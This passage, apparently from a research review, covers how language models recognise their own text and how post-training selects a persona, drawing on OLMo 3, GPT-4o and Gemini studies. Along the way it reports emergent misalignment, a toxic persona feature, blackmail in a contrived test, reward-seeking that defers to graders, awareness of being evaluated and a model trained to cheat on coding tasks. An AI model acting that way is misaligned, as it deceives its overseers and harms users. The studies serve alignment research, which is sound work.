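Chat answers and web pages differ in much more than authorship, so G. and Lindsey also ran a more controlled comparison. Five instruct models (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families) answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's answers were easier to predict in general, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

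G. and Lindsey also varied the format for Llama, presenting the answers as the Assistant's turn, the user's turn, or plain text. Llama's own answers gave the lowest entropy in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn. When they told all five models to speak as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default Assistant.

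The Llama base model showed no such advantage on the same answers. This control is weaker than it looks, because the instruct model wrote the "self" answers, so the base model wasn't reading its own output. The OLMo 3 comparison below is a better control because each checkpoint reads text it wrote itself. Neither result settles the claim in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that larger base models often notice that they are generating text, because that text drifts away from the text they trained on. Commenters disputed that claim, and the support offered for it was anecdotal.

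The difference in entropy also depends on model size. In the matched comparisons, instruct models of about 2 billion parameters had about the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. As size increased, entropy on a model's own text fell relative to other models' text, and it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower at about 70 billion parameters. G. and Lindsey's headline figure is that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy, across model families and sizes. That ratio can't describe the matched comparison at 2 billion parameters, where there is almost no gap, so the matched comparisons are better evidence of self-recognition.

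### The effect at each stage of OLMo 3

G. and Lindsey tested four checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B to find out which training stage produces the effect. They gave each checkpoint its own answers and those of the five models above.

| Checkpoint | In the Assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| SFT | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
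| DPO | Lower entropy on own text | Lower entropy on own text |
| RLVR | Gap widens | Gap widens most |

SFT produces a form of self-recognition that depends on the Assistant's role marker. DPO extends this recognition to text without the marker, and RLVR strengthens it.

This differs from concept injection, where the SFT checkpoint's reports were uninformative and discrimination first appeared after DPO. Evidently, not every response that depends on a model's own output requires a contrastive loss. The comparison is imperfect because Macar and colleagues used the later OLMo 3.1 release and a different kind of test. Measuring entropy requires no answer from the model, so a habit of saying yes can't affect the result. SFT may teach a model to respond to its own text without teaching it to report anything about itself.

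The result also poses a problem for the argument from action. The effect appears at SFT, but OLMo 3 does not train on its own answers until RL. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the effect does not require on-policy training. They suggest that it may depend on how developers select the data, or on training only on the Assistant's turns. Either explanation would be a reason to drop the claim that a model must learn from the results of its own actions, but keep the claim that training it to play one role makes it treat that role differently.

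The gap widened at RLVR, but training on the model's own answers is not the only possible cause. G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which the clipping in GRPO lowered entropy even with random rewards. Each checkpoint also reads answers it has just written, so the test text changes from stage to stage. If a training stage makes a model's answers more predictable, the model's entropy on them can fall even if it has become no better at recognising them. Testing every checkpoint on the same set of answers, drawn from all the checkpoints, would help to separate these explanations.

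Training data can determine the stage at which answers become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from OLMo 3 7B checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line of models | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
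|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct use the same three objectives in the same order, yet DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two teacher models wrote the reasoning examples for Think's SFT, while Instruct's came from a broader mix of sources. Results also varied within OLMo 2, where Yang and colleagues found that SFT narrowed the 7B model more than DPO did on a story-writing task, while the reverse was true of the 13B model. If the stage at which answers narrow depends this much on the recipe, the stage at which the self-text advantage appears may depend on it too.

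RL-Zero offers the most direct test of the argument from action, because all of its post-training uses the model's own answers and it keeps most of the base model's diversity. If an RL-Zero model showed a clear advantage on its own text, that would be hard to explain by loss of diversity alone. G. and Lindsey did not test RL-Zero. Ai2's RL-Zero models have only 7 billion parameters, and G. and Lindsey found a much smaller effect at that size than at 70 billion, so finding no advantage would be only weak evidence against the argument.

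### How surprise changes entropy

G. and Lindsey looked for a mechanism in the surprise of each token the model reads. If the model gave token $w$ a probability $P(w)$ just before reading it, the surprise is

$$S=-\log P(w).$$

A token's surprise, $-\log P(w)$, is low when the model gave that token a high probability. When the model samples from its unadjusted distribution, the average surprise equals the entropy, $H=\sum_w P(w)\,[-\log P(w)]$. Text by another author will usually contain more tokens to which the model gave low probability. A model could therefore respond differently to its own text based only on how well it predicts that text.

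In the experiment, G. and Lindsey held the context fixed, appended one token from among the model's possible next tokens, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the prediction that followed. They repeated this for 20 tokens, ranging from very likely to unlikely, in each of many contexts. The results fitted a straight line,

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

The left side is the proportional change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, which is how far the token's surprise exceeded its expected value, relative to the entropy. The slope $a$ was similar for the Llama 3.1 70B base model on web text and for the instruct model both on web text and in chat. The intercept $\beta$ was strongly negative in chat and near zero in the other two cases.

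To illustrate what the intercept $\beta$ does, suppose that $a=0.4$ and $H=2$ nats, and that the model reads a token with a surprise of 1 nat. The excess surprise is $-0.5$, so the entropy falls by 20% with $\beta=0$ and by 50% with $\beta=-0.3$. If the token is exactly as surprising as expected, the entropy stays the same with $\beta=0$ and falls by 30% with $\beta=-0.3$. Post-training thus appears to leave the basic response to surprise in place and to add a further drop in entropy in chat.

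That extra drop may not be a sign of self-recognition, because G. and Lindsey measured the chat cases at the start of the answer and the web cases within passages of text. The first word of an answer often determines much of what follows, so the position could account for part of the difference. At that point the model has also read only one token of "its own" answer.

G. and Lindsey then tested whether an internal representation of surprise controls output entropy. They grouped the model's activations into bands by the surprise of the incoming token, averaged each band, and steered the model towards one average at a time. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it, which is good evidence that the representation has a causal role. The model also represents its own entropy, but steering along that representation across a range of 0.93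 nats moved output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat.

This mechanism could explain how off-policy training produces an on-policy effect. SFT makes the model more confident in the Assistant's turns. When the model then writes in that role, it mostly chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability, so surprise is low. This lowers the entropy of the next prediction, which makes the next token even more predictable. G. and Lindsey offer this as a possible explanation and say they do not have a full account.

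### Reports of inserted text

Lower entropy does not mean that the model can say which text is its own. G. and Lindsey tested explicit reports using prefills, words that someone else places at the start of the model's answer. The tests rely on the model's tendency to settle on a topic in advance. Given a prompt such as "Think of a food", the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly chose the same topic across 50 answers, while the base model's choices varied more.

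The instruct model's entropy rose when a prefill forced a different topic. For example, G. and Lindsey took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when this opening followed the open-ended food prompt than when it followed the haggis request. The same held for all eight topics. The base model showed the reverse. The rise depends on whether the words fit what the model would have written at that point. It can't be a response to another writer's style, because the model had written the opening used in both cases.

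In the explicit test, the model answered a prompt and then judged whether the start of its answer had been prefilled, having been warned that this would be true half of the time. G. and Lindsey intervened on the key–value cache, which stores a key vector and a value vector at every layer for each token already read. Earlier tokens can affect the processing of later ones only through these vectors, so overwriting them changes what the model can retrieve about the earlier text without changing the text itself.

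In one version, the model wrote freely about a food, and G. and Lindsey replaced the cache for the user's prompt with the cache from the haggis request. The answer no longer matched the stored prompt, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. They could induce this error in all eight topics, although when they had to make the swap varied. In the other version, the model received the haggis prefill after the open-ended prompt, and they again swapped in the cache from the haggis request. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics they tested. After the swap, the probability was 0.16 in one topic and below 0.01 in the rest.

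The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse it. The model must therefore make the comparison at that point, when it has to give a verdict. To see whether the comparison uses the surprise representation, they split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. Explicit detection therefore seems to use a different pathway from the entropy response.

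G. and Lindsey interpret the cache as holding the model's intention. But the swapped cache came from a prompt that named haggis, so the swap also changed what the user appeared to have asked for. The model may have compared the answer with the request, as any reader could, rather than with its own plan. Lindsey's earlier experiment with the word "bread" avoids this problem because the added vector changed the model's internal state but not the request. Lindsey suggests that models may recognise their own output by checking text against their earlier intentions.

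Results from newer models also suggest that whether a model reports foreign text is separate from how it otherwise responds to it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's stable preferences on trivial matters, such as indie games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned unaltered text. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. Across models, the correlation between detection accuracy and returning to the usual preference was only 0.08. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to identify it but had little consistent effect on whether they departed from it. Some of the cues were superficial. In one test, Opus 4.5 pointed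 to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and its answers changed substantially once Wang and colleagues removed them.

### Recognition or familiarity

All the entropy results might reflect confidence in familiar text rather than a representation of that text as the model's own. A model's own answers are, almost by definition, the ones it predicts best. If predictable text lowers entropy, every model should be most certain on its own text, whether or not it represents who wrote it.

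Yang and colleagues support this reading. They replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens. In both base and post-trained models, uncertainty jumped, then fell as the model continued. In another experiment, the Llama 3 70B base model wrote most of an answer, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied single words wherever the base model was unsure. These few words sharply reduced the base model's uncertainty. Familiar phrasing can therefore make a model more certain even if it did not write the words.

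The result of one of G. and Lindsey's controls is harder to explain this way. They kept the instruct model and the chat format fixed and replaced the Assistant's turns with turns by a small Qwen model. The directions that represented given levels of entropy and surprise were almost entirely different for the two kinds of text. They compared activations at matching levels, so a difference in average surprise does not account for this, but the content and quality of the small model's answers might. A better control would use another author's text that the model predicts as well as its own, token by token. G. and Lindsey report no such test.

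The same dispute arose earlier over self-preference, the tendency of a language model to overrate its own answers when it acts as a judge. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) attributes this tendency to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Most of the models in the study favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than human judges did. At a given perplexity, four of six open models favoured their own answers about as often as other models' answers. On this account, a judge can overrate its own answers without recognising them as its own, because it favours low-perplexity text.

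*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, judges still favoured their own, by a ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 means no bias. On the coding benchmark, the ratio rose to 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own. However, a quarter of all answers covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own answers may cluster at the low end of that range.

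Explicit judgements of authorship fit the familiarity account less well. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed the model single texts and asked whether it had written them. It distinguished its own writing from human writing in three of four datasets, with 57 to 66% accuracy, while the base model was at chance. When the model had to choose between two texts, perplexity barely predicted its choice. In one dataset, its own text had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs, so a model that relied on perplexity would have been right nearly every time.

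Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model claims to have written a text. Adding it around layer 16 made the model claim authorship of any text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship. Removing the direction reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. They interpret the direction as related to a concept of "self". However, the texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. When the texts were made equally long, the model mostly failed to distinguish its own writing from other AI models' writing. It may have learned what a chat assistant sounds like and claimed texts that sounded like one.

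G. and Lindsey suggest that their two routes could reconcile these findings, with familiarity driving the entropy response and perhaps self-preference, and a separate process producing explicit claims of authorship. Other evidence suggests that models carry more information about authorship than their answers show. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3 8B's activations separated its own text from text by people and by ChatGPT, although its answers about authorship averaged 39% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the activations also separated the human text from ChatGPT's, so they may record style in general. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to name which of them had written a text. They performed close to chance, and at most five ever named themselves.

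Explicit recognition also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. This kind of fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and it reduced the models' ability to recognise their own text to chance. Further fine-tuning on a self-recognition task could reverse the bad behaviour, but so could fine-tuning on other tasks that restored lost abilities, so the reversal did not require self-recognition training.

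## The view that training selects a persona and the data matter more than the objective

OLMo 3 responded differently to its own text before it had trained on any of it. One possible reason is that the example answers, whoever wrote them, had already taught the model which character to play. Some researchers think most of post-training works this way, by making one of the many characters learned in pretraining the default. On this view, the objective matters mainly through the evidence it supplies about which character is speaking. There is good evidence that data shape a model's character, but most of it comes from experiments that kept the objective fixed, so it doesn't show that data matter more than the objective.

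### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave the idea its current name and credited it to earlier writers, including janus. To predict text well, a model has to predict what the people in the text will say, which depends on their goals, beliefs and manner. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. They distinguish the network, which simulates them, from the Assistant, the character whose turns it writes in a chat. Post-training refines the network's model of the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

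To predict the effect of training on a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, one asks what sort of character would answer $x$ with $y$. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version of the idea, training resembles Bayesian updating. If the base model gives character $k$ a weight $p(k)$, then training on a dataset $D$ changes the weight to

$$p(k\mid D)\;\propto\; p(k)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}p(y\mid x,k).$$

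Suppose the model gives a weight of 99% to an honest programmer, who leaves a certain security hole in 1% of programs, and 1% to a malicious one, who leaves it in 50%. One program with the hole raises the malicious programmer's weight to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for the hole, both programmers would have included it and the weights would not have changed.

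Models trained on insecure code often become malicious in unrelated conversations. Explicitly requesting insecure code in the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevents this. The answers and the loss function stay the same, so the difference must come from what the answers imply in context. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

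Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian version too strong for the evidence, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. RL can teach a randomly initialised network to play superhuman chess with no human games to imitate. RL can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any persona, and they expect such behaviour to become more likely as developers use more post-training.

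This view is also a reason to be cautious about what models say about themselves. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors". When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The models probably took these self-descriptions from characters in their training text, and neither description is evidence that a model was monitoring its own state.

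### How researchers find persona features

If post-training selects among existing characters, the base model's activations should already contain directions that represent them. Marks and colleagues describe two lines of work that support this. In the first, Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors" for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To find such a vector, researchers have a model answer questions under instructions to display the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtract the average activations:

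$$v_{\text{trait}}=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Adding a trait's vector to the residual stream makes the model show that trait. System prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all move the model along that vector. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training resembles conditioning on a prompt. Chen and colleagues also broke the "evil" vector down into finer features for manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to examples of these in pretraining text.

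Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's representations with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. Steering a model away from that extreme can make it respond as if it were not an AI, and emotional conversations can cause a similar drift without steering. The axis also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters, so post-training appears to have placed the Assistant on an existing axis. This axis is a better candidate for a model's representation of itself than a vector for evil, which also responds to evil characters in a story.

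Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased, because features that post-training creates may be harder to interpret than features it reuses. Researchers would then mostly find the reused ones.

### The toxic persona feature

In the most detailed study of a persona feature, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined how bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task to unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

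To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million sparse features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They steered the original chat model with each feature, then varied the steering strength for the 40 most effective. They kept the ten that most increased misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

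The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. In chats, it activates on prompts to play a character without restrictions. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm or satire, so a model trained on bad advice may partly be learning to play someone who doesn't mean what they say.

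Wang and colleagues also tested whether activating this feature lowers the SFT loss. They steered the original model towards it, without any training, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. SFT can therefore make bad answers more probable just by activating a feature the model already has, as persona selection predicts.

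The toxic persona feature was a more sensitive measure of misalignment than the model's answers. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. After training on insecure code, 35 small steps of SFT on correct health advice cut misalignment to 0.5%, but the feature did not return to its original level.

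Work on other models supports a pretraining origin. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened others related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and comparing them with random directions.

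Selection may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its ability to answer questionnaires as different people, then checking whether the Assistant still becomes harmful.

### Bad data under SFT and RL

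Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini on insecure code and three kinds of advice, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The models became misaligned on unrelated questions, although this took many more steps than with SFT. In their written reasoning, these models mentioned characters other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", much more often than models rewarded for accurate answers did. Because a grader's score contains far less information than a complete example answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad misalignment may draw on a representation the model already had.

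Wang and colleagues have come closest to testing directly whether SFT and RL on bad data select the same persona, but they report the toxic persona feature's activity only in versions of GPT-4o that had gone through SFT. They judged the RL models by their answers and written reasoning, so the feature's activity can't be compared between the two methods. A direct test would train copies of one model by each method until their answers were equally bad, then compare the copies' internal features using the same dictionary.

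RL and SFT did differ in how much earlier safety training affected the model's behaviour. Under RL, a helpful-only version of o3-mini became much more misaligned than the safety-trained version, whereas safety training made little difference to GPT-4o under SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more for on-policy methods. RL can reinforce only the answers that a model samples, so a model that rarely gives malicious answers has few chances to learn from them. SFT supplies the answers, even those the model would be very unlikely to produce. This is still a hypothesis, since the two comparisons used different models.

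Who wrote the training data mattered, as well as what it said. On some human-written datasets, GPT-4o became incoherent and sometimes misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of SFT. This happened whether the answers were good or bad, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o first rewrote the human answers, often with barely noticeable changes, models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original answers were too far from what the model would have written itself. If so, the effect of the data depends on how closely the text resembles the model's own writing, as well as on the character it depicts.

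### Traits that Gemini takes from its teacher

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence on a much broader set of traits. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the finished products on moral dilemmas, refusals, awareness of being tested, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 user prompts. The results were very similar, which suggests that RL and the other later stages changed little that these tests measure. The researchers do not claim that this applies to other model families, and they say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

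This finding concerns a stage of training. If an RL-trained model wrote the SFT answers, a trait could appear at the SFT stage even though RL had first produced it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) makes the related point that once a teacher model has a behaviour, perhaps through RL, the behaviour is easier to pass on to later models.

In that second study, the researchers looked for the source of three Gemini traits: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on four different sets of answers to them. The first set was OLMo 3's original training answers, which came from QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5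 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini wrote the answers and largely disappeared when other models did. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts, but changing which model wrote the answers had little effect on it.

The researchers then separated out the 734 prompts for which an answer from Gemini or the OLMo data mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. But when they used Gemini's answers throughout and dropped the 734 prompts, date confusion hardly changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

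Persona selection could explain these results. Dropping the prompts removes some evidence that the Assistant is a character with the trait, but the remaining answers may still point to that character, while replacing the answers adds evidence for a different one. The researchers consider their results only mild support for this account, since the remaining answers may contain faint examples of the trait that a filter would miss. The three traits also responded differently, so the model probably did not simply learn a single "Gemini" character.

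All these runs used SFT, so they show that data matter when the objective is fixed, but not how much would change if the objective varied. Date confusion is relevant to self-representation because it concerns the model's beliefs about its own situation, but the researchers measured only what the model wrote, not its internal representations.

### Preference pairs and values in OLMo 3

Preference data can change a model's character in ways its developers did not intend. In a case Ai2 described in September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire found that preference training had made OLMo 3 generally more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual preference pairs in which the chosen answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it.

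Goodfire also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for. One group of preference pairs involved fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and training on the data made OLMo 3 more willing to write such stories. An effect this specific looks more like a preference learned from a particular group of examples than the choice of a general character.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied broader traits. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Sun and colleagues predicted the changes during DPO from the preference data alone, without training the model. Their method compares differences in activations on the DPO data with a vector for each value. In simplified form, if $h(y)$ is the average activation on an answer and $v$ is the vector for a value, the predicted change is

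$$s_v=\mathbb{E}\big[(h(y_w)-h(y_l))\cdot v\big].$$

A positive score means the chosen answers express a value more strongly than the rejected ones, so DPO should strengthen that value. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.74, where 1 would mean the predictions put the values in the right order. This is good evidence that the data determine which traits DPO strengthens. But the score depends as much on the rejected answers as on the chosen ones, so the same chosen answers could strengthen a trait under SFT and weaken it under DPO.

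### Personas under reinforcement learning

RL is a harder test for persona selection, because a reward need not describe any character. *What am I, if not an AI?* used GRPO to train Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to stop identifying as AI, without telling them what to be instead. The training used roughly 200 questions about identity. Another language model scored the answers, and avoiding references to being an AI counted for 60% of the reward. In most runs, Mistral came to present itself as a Catholic American woman. Llama's characters varied more, but most were rural, working-class Americans.

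Since the objective and the prompts were the same for both models, the difference must come from the models themselves, as persona selection predicts. GRPO may also explain why a run settles on one character. If several human characters earn similar rewards, the ones the model samples more often get reinforced more often, so a small initial advantage, or chance, can grow into a stable identity. However, the experiment measured only the models' outputs, and a model can learn to call itself a woman without any change in how it tracks its own states.

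The same caution applies to Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), who used GRPO to encourage models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The models graded their own answers against a rubric, and these expressions increased. Because the reward favoured such expressions, the increase is weak evidence of a new self-representation.

*RL creates split personas* amends the persona selection view by proposing that, with enough RL, a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in its current context. Such a model might cheat on programming tasks but behave well in conversation. One reward-seeking model described in discussion of the paper looked aligned whenever grading was not salient and did not seem to be aware of its own tendency to cheat. If this is right, RL can change a model's behavior without a matching change in its self-descriptions.

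Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI have measured reward-seeking more directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define it as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these stated that graders reward a coding style $f$ while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

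$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes }f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes }f).$$

If the copies use the style 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during RL, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, what the model believed the grader rewarded affected its willingness to break a promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

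SFT on suitable data can also make a model defer to graders, so RL is not the only way to produce such a gap. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority (users, graders or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, each version consistently favoured its target. The test shows that beliefs about graders affect behaviour, but it does not identify the internal structure responsible, and a representation of a grader is not in itself a representation of the model.

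*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often the Think model states in its reasoning that it is being tested. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose substantially with SFT, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR, so more post-training did not always increase it. The rate roughly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differ only in about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data.

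That last comparison also shows why it is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. The answers used in RL training change as the model changes, even when the prompts stay the same, so more RL means both more training on the objective and different data.

### Whose perspective the representations take

Anthropic's work on a "global workspace" provides evidence from inside a model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for reading which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

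$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call the Jacobian lens to compare a post-trained Claude model with its base model on the same text. The method multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into token probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words.

In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain has gone. Partway through that sentence, the post-trained model's list included "unsafe" and "WARNING", while the base model's list had words like "pain" and "feels". In nine prompts mentioning a bereavement, words of sympathy also ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was still reading the user's message. The base model wrote similarly sympathetic replies but tended to represent the sympathy only once the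 Assistant's turn began. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that post-training gives these representations the Assistant's point of view.

Marks and colleagues found a related effect in behaviour, where the Assistant's preferences affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

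Three further experiments by Gurnee and colleagues come closer to self-monitoring.

- When Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn. They did not do so when it spoke as Claude, or in the base model.
- When a prefill made Sonnet 4.5 choose an option it did not prefer, the word "BUT" became prominent in the lens. The model still went on to defend the choice in 88% of cases.
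- When the instruction was to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, the concept appeared in the lens for both models. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues are most cautious about the third result, since the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. But the experiments as a whole go beyond the original idea that post-training selects one character from many. The Assistant seems to have gained a privileged position, with its reactions present even while the model reads someone else's words. None of the comparisons separates SFT, preference training and RL, so the change could come from any of them.

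Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to compare training stages in a model that had been deliberately trained to cheat. The model first trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tasks, then learned to cheat during RL, and finally went through safety training. They gave it ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens. These words were almost absent in a baseline model, already common after training on the documents alone, more common after RL, and less common after safety training. The signal was strongest when the reply had to begin with "I", so it may be linked to how the model represents itself. The changes across stages favour the view that data come first and RL amplifies what they put in place, although no version of the model went through RL without the documents.

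Gurnee and colleagues also changed internal representations through imitation alone. They took tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, added a question asking the model to reflect, and fine-tuned the model only on answers about ethical principles. The model then behaved better on similar tasks, even without being asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. SFT can therefore affect what a model represents in situations where it has no example answer to copy.

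### The same chosen answers under SFT and DPO

The persona-selection view has the most trouble explaining training runs in which only the loss changed. SFT on OLMo 3's chosen answers left the model's score for detecting injected concepts below zero, while DPO on the same pairs raised it well above zero. If the chosen answers show which persona is speaking, both objectives should select roughly the same one.

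A simple model shows how the view could accommodate some difference. Suppose that the network mixes characters with weights $w_k$, that character $k$ writes answer $y$ with probability $p_k(y)$, and that training can change only the weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability that character $k$ wrote $y$ is

$$r_k(y)=\frac{w_k\,p_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y)}.$$

If the weights are a softmax of adjustable scores, a small training step changes character $k$'s score in proportion to

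$$\text{SFT: } r_k(y_w)-w_k,\qquad \text{DPO: } r_k(y_w)-r_k(y_l),\qquad \text{GRPO: } \sum_i A_i\,r_k(y_i),$$

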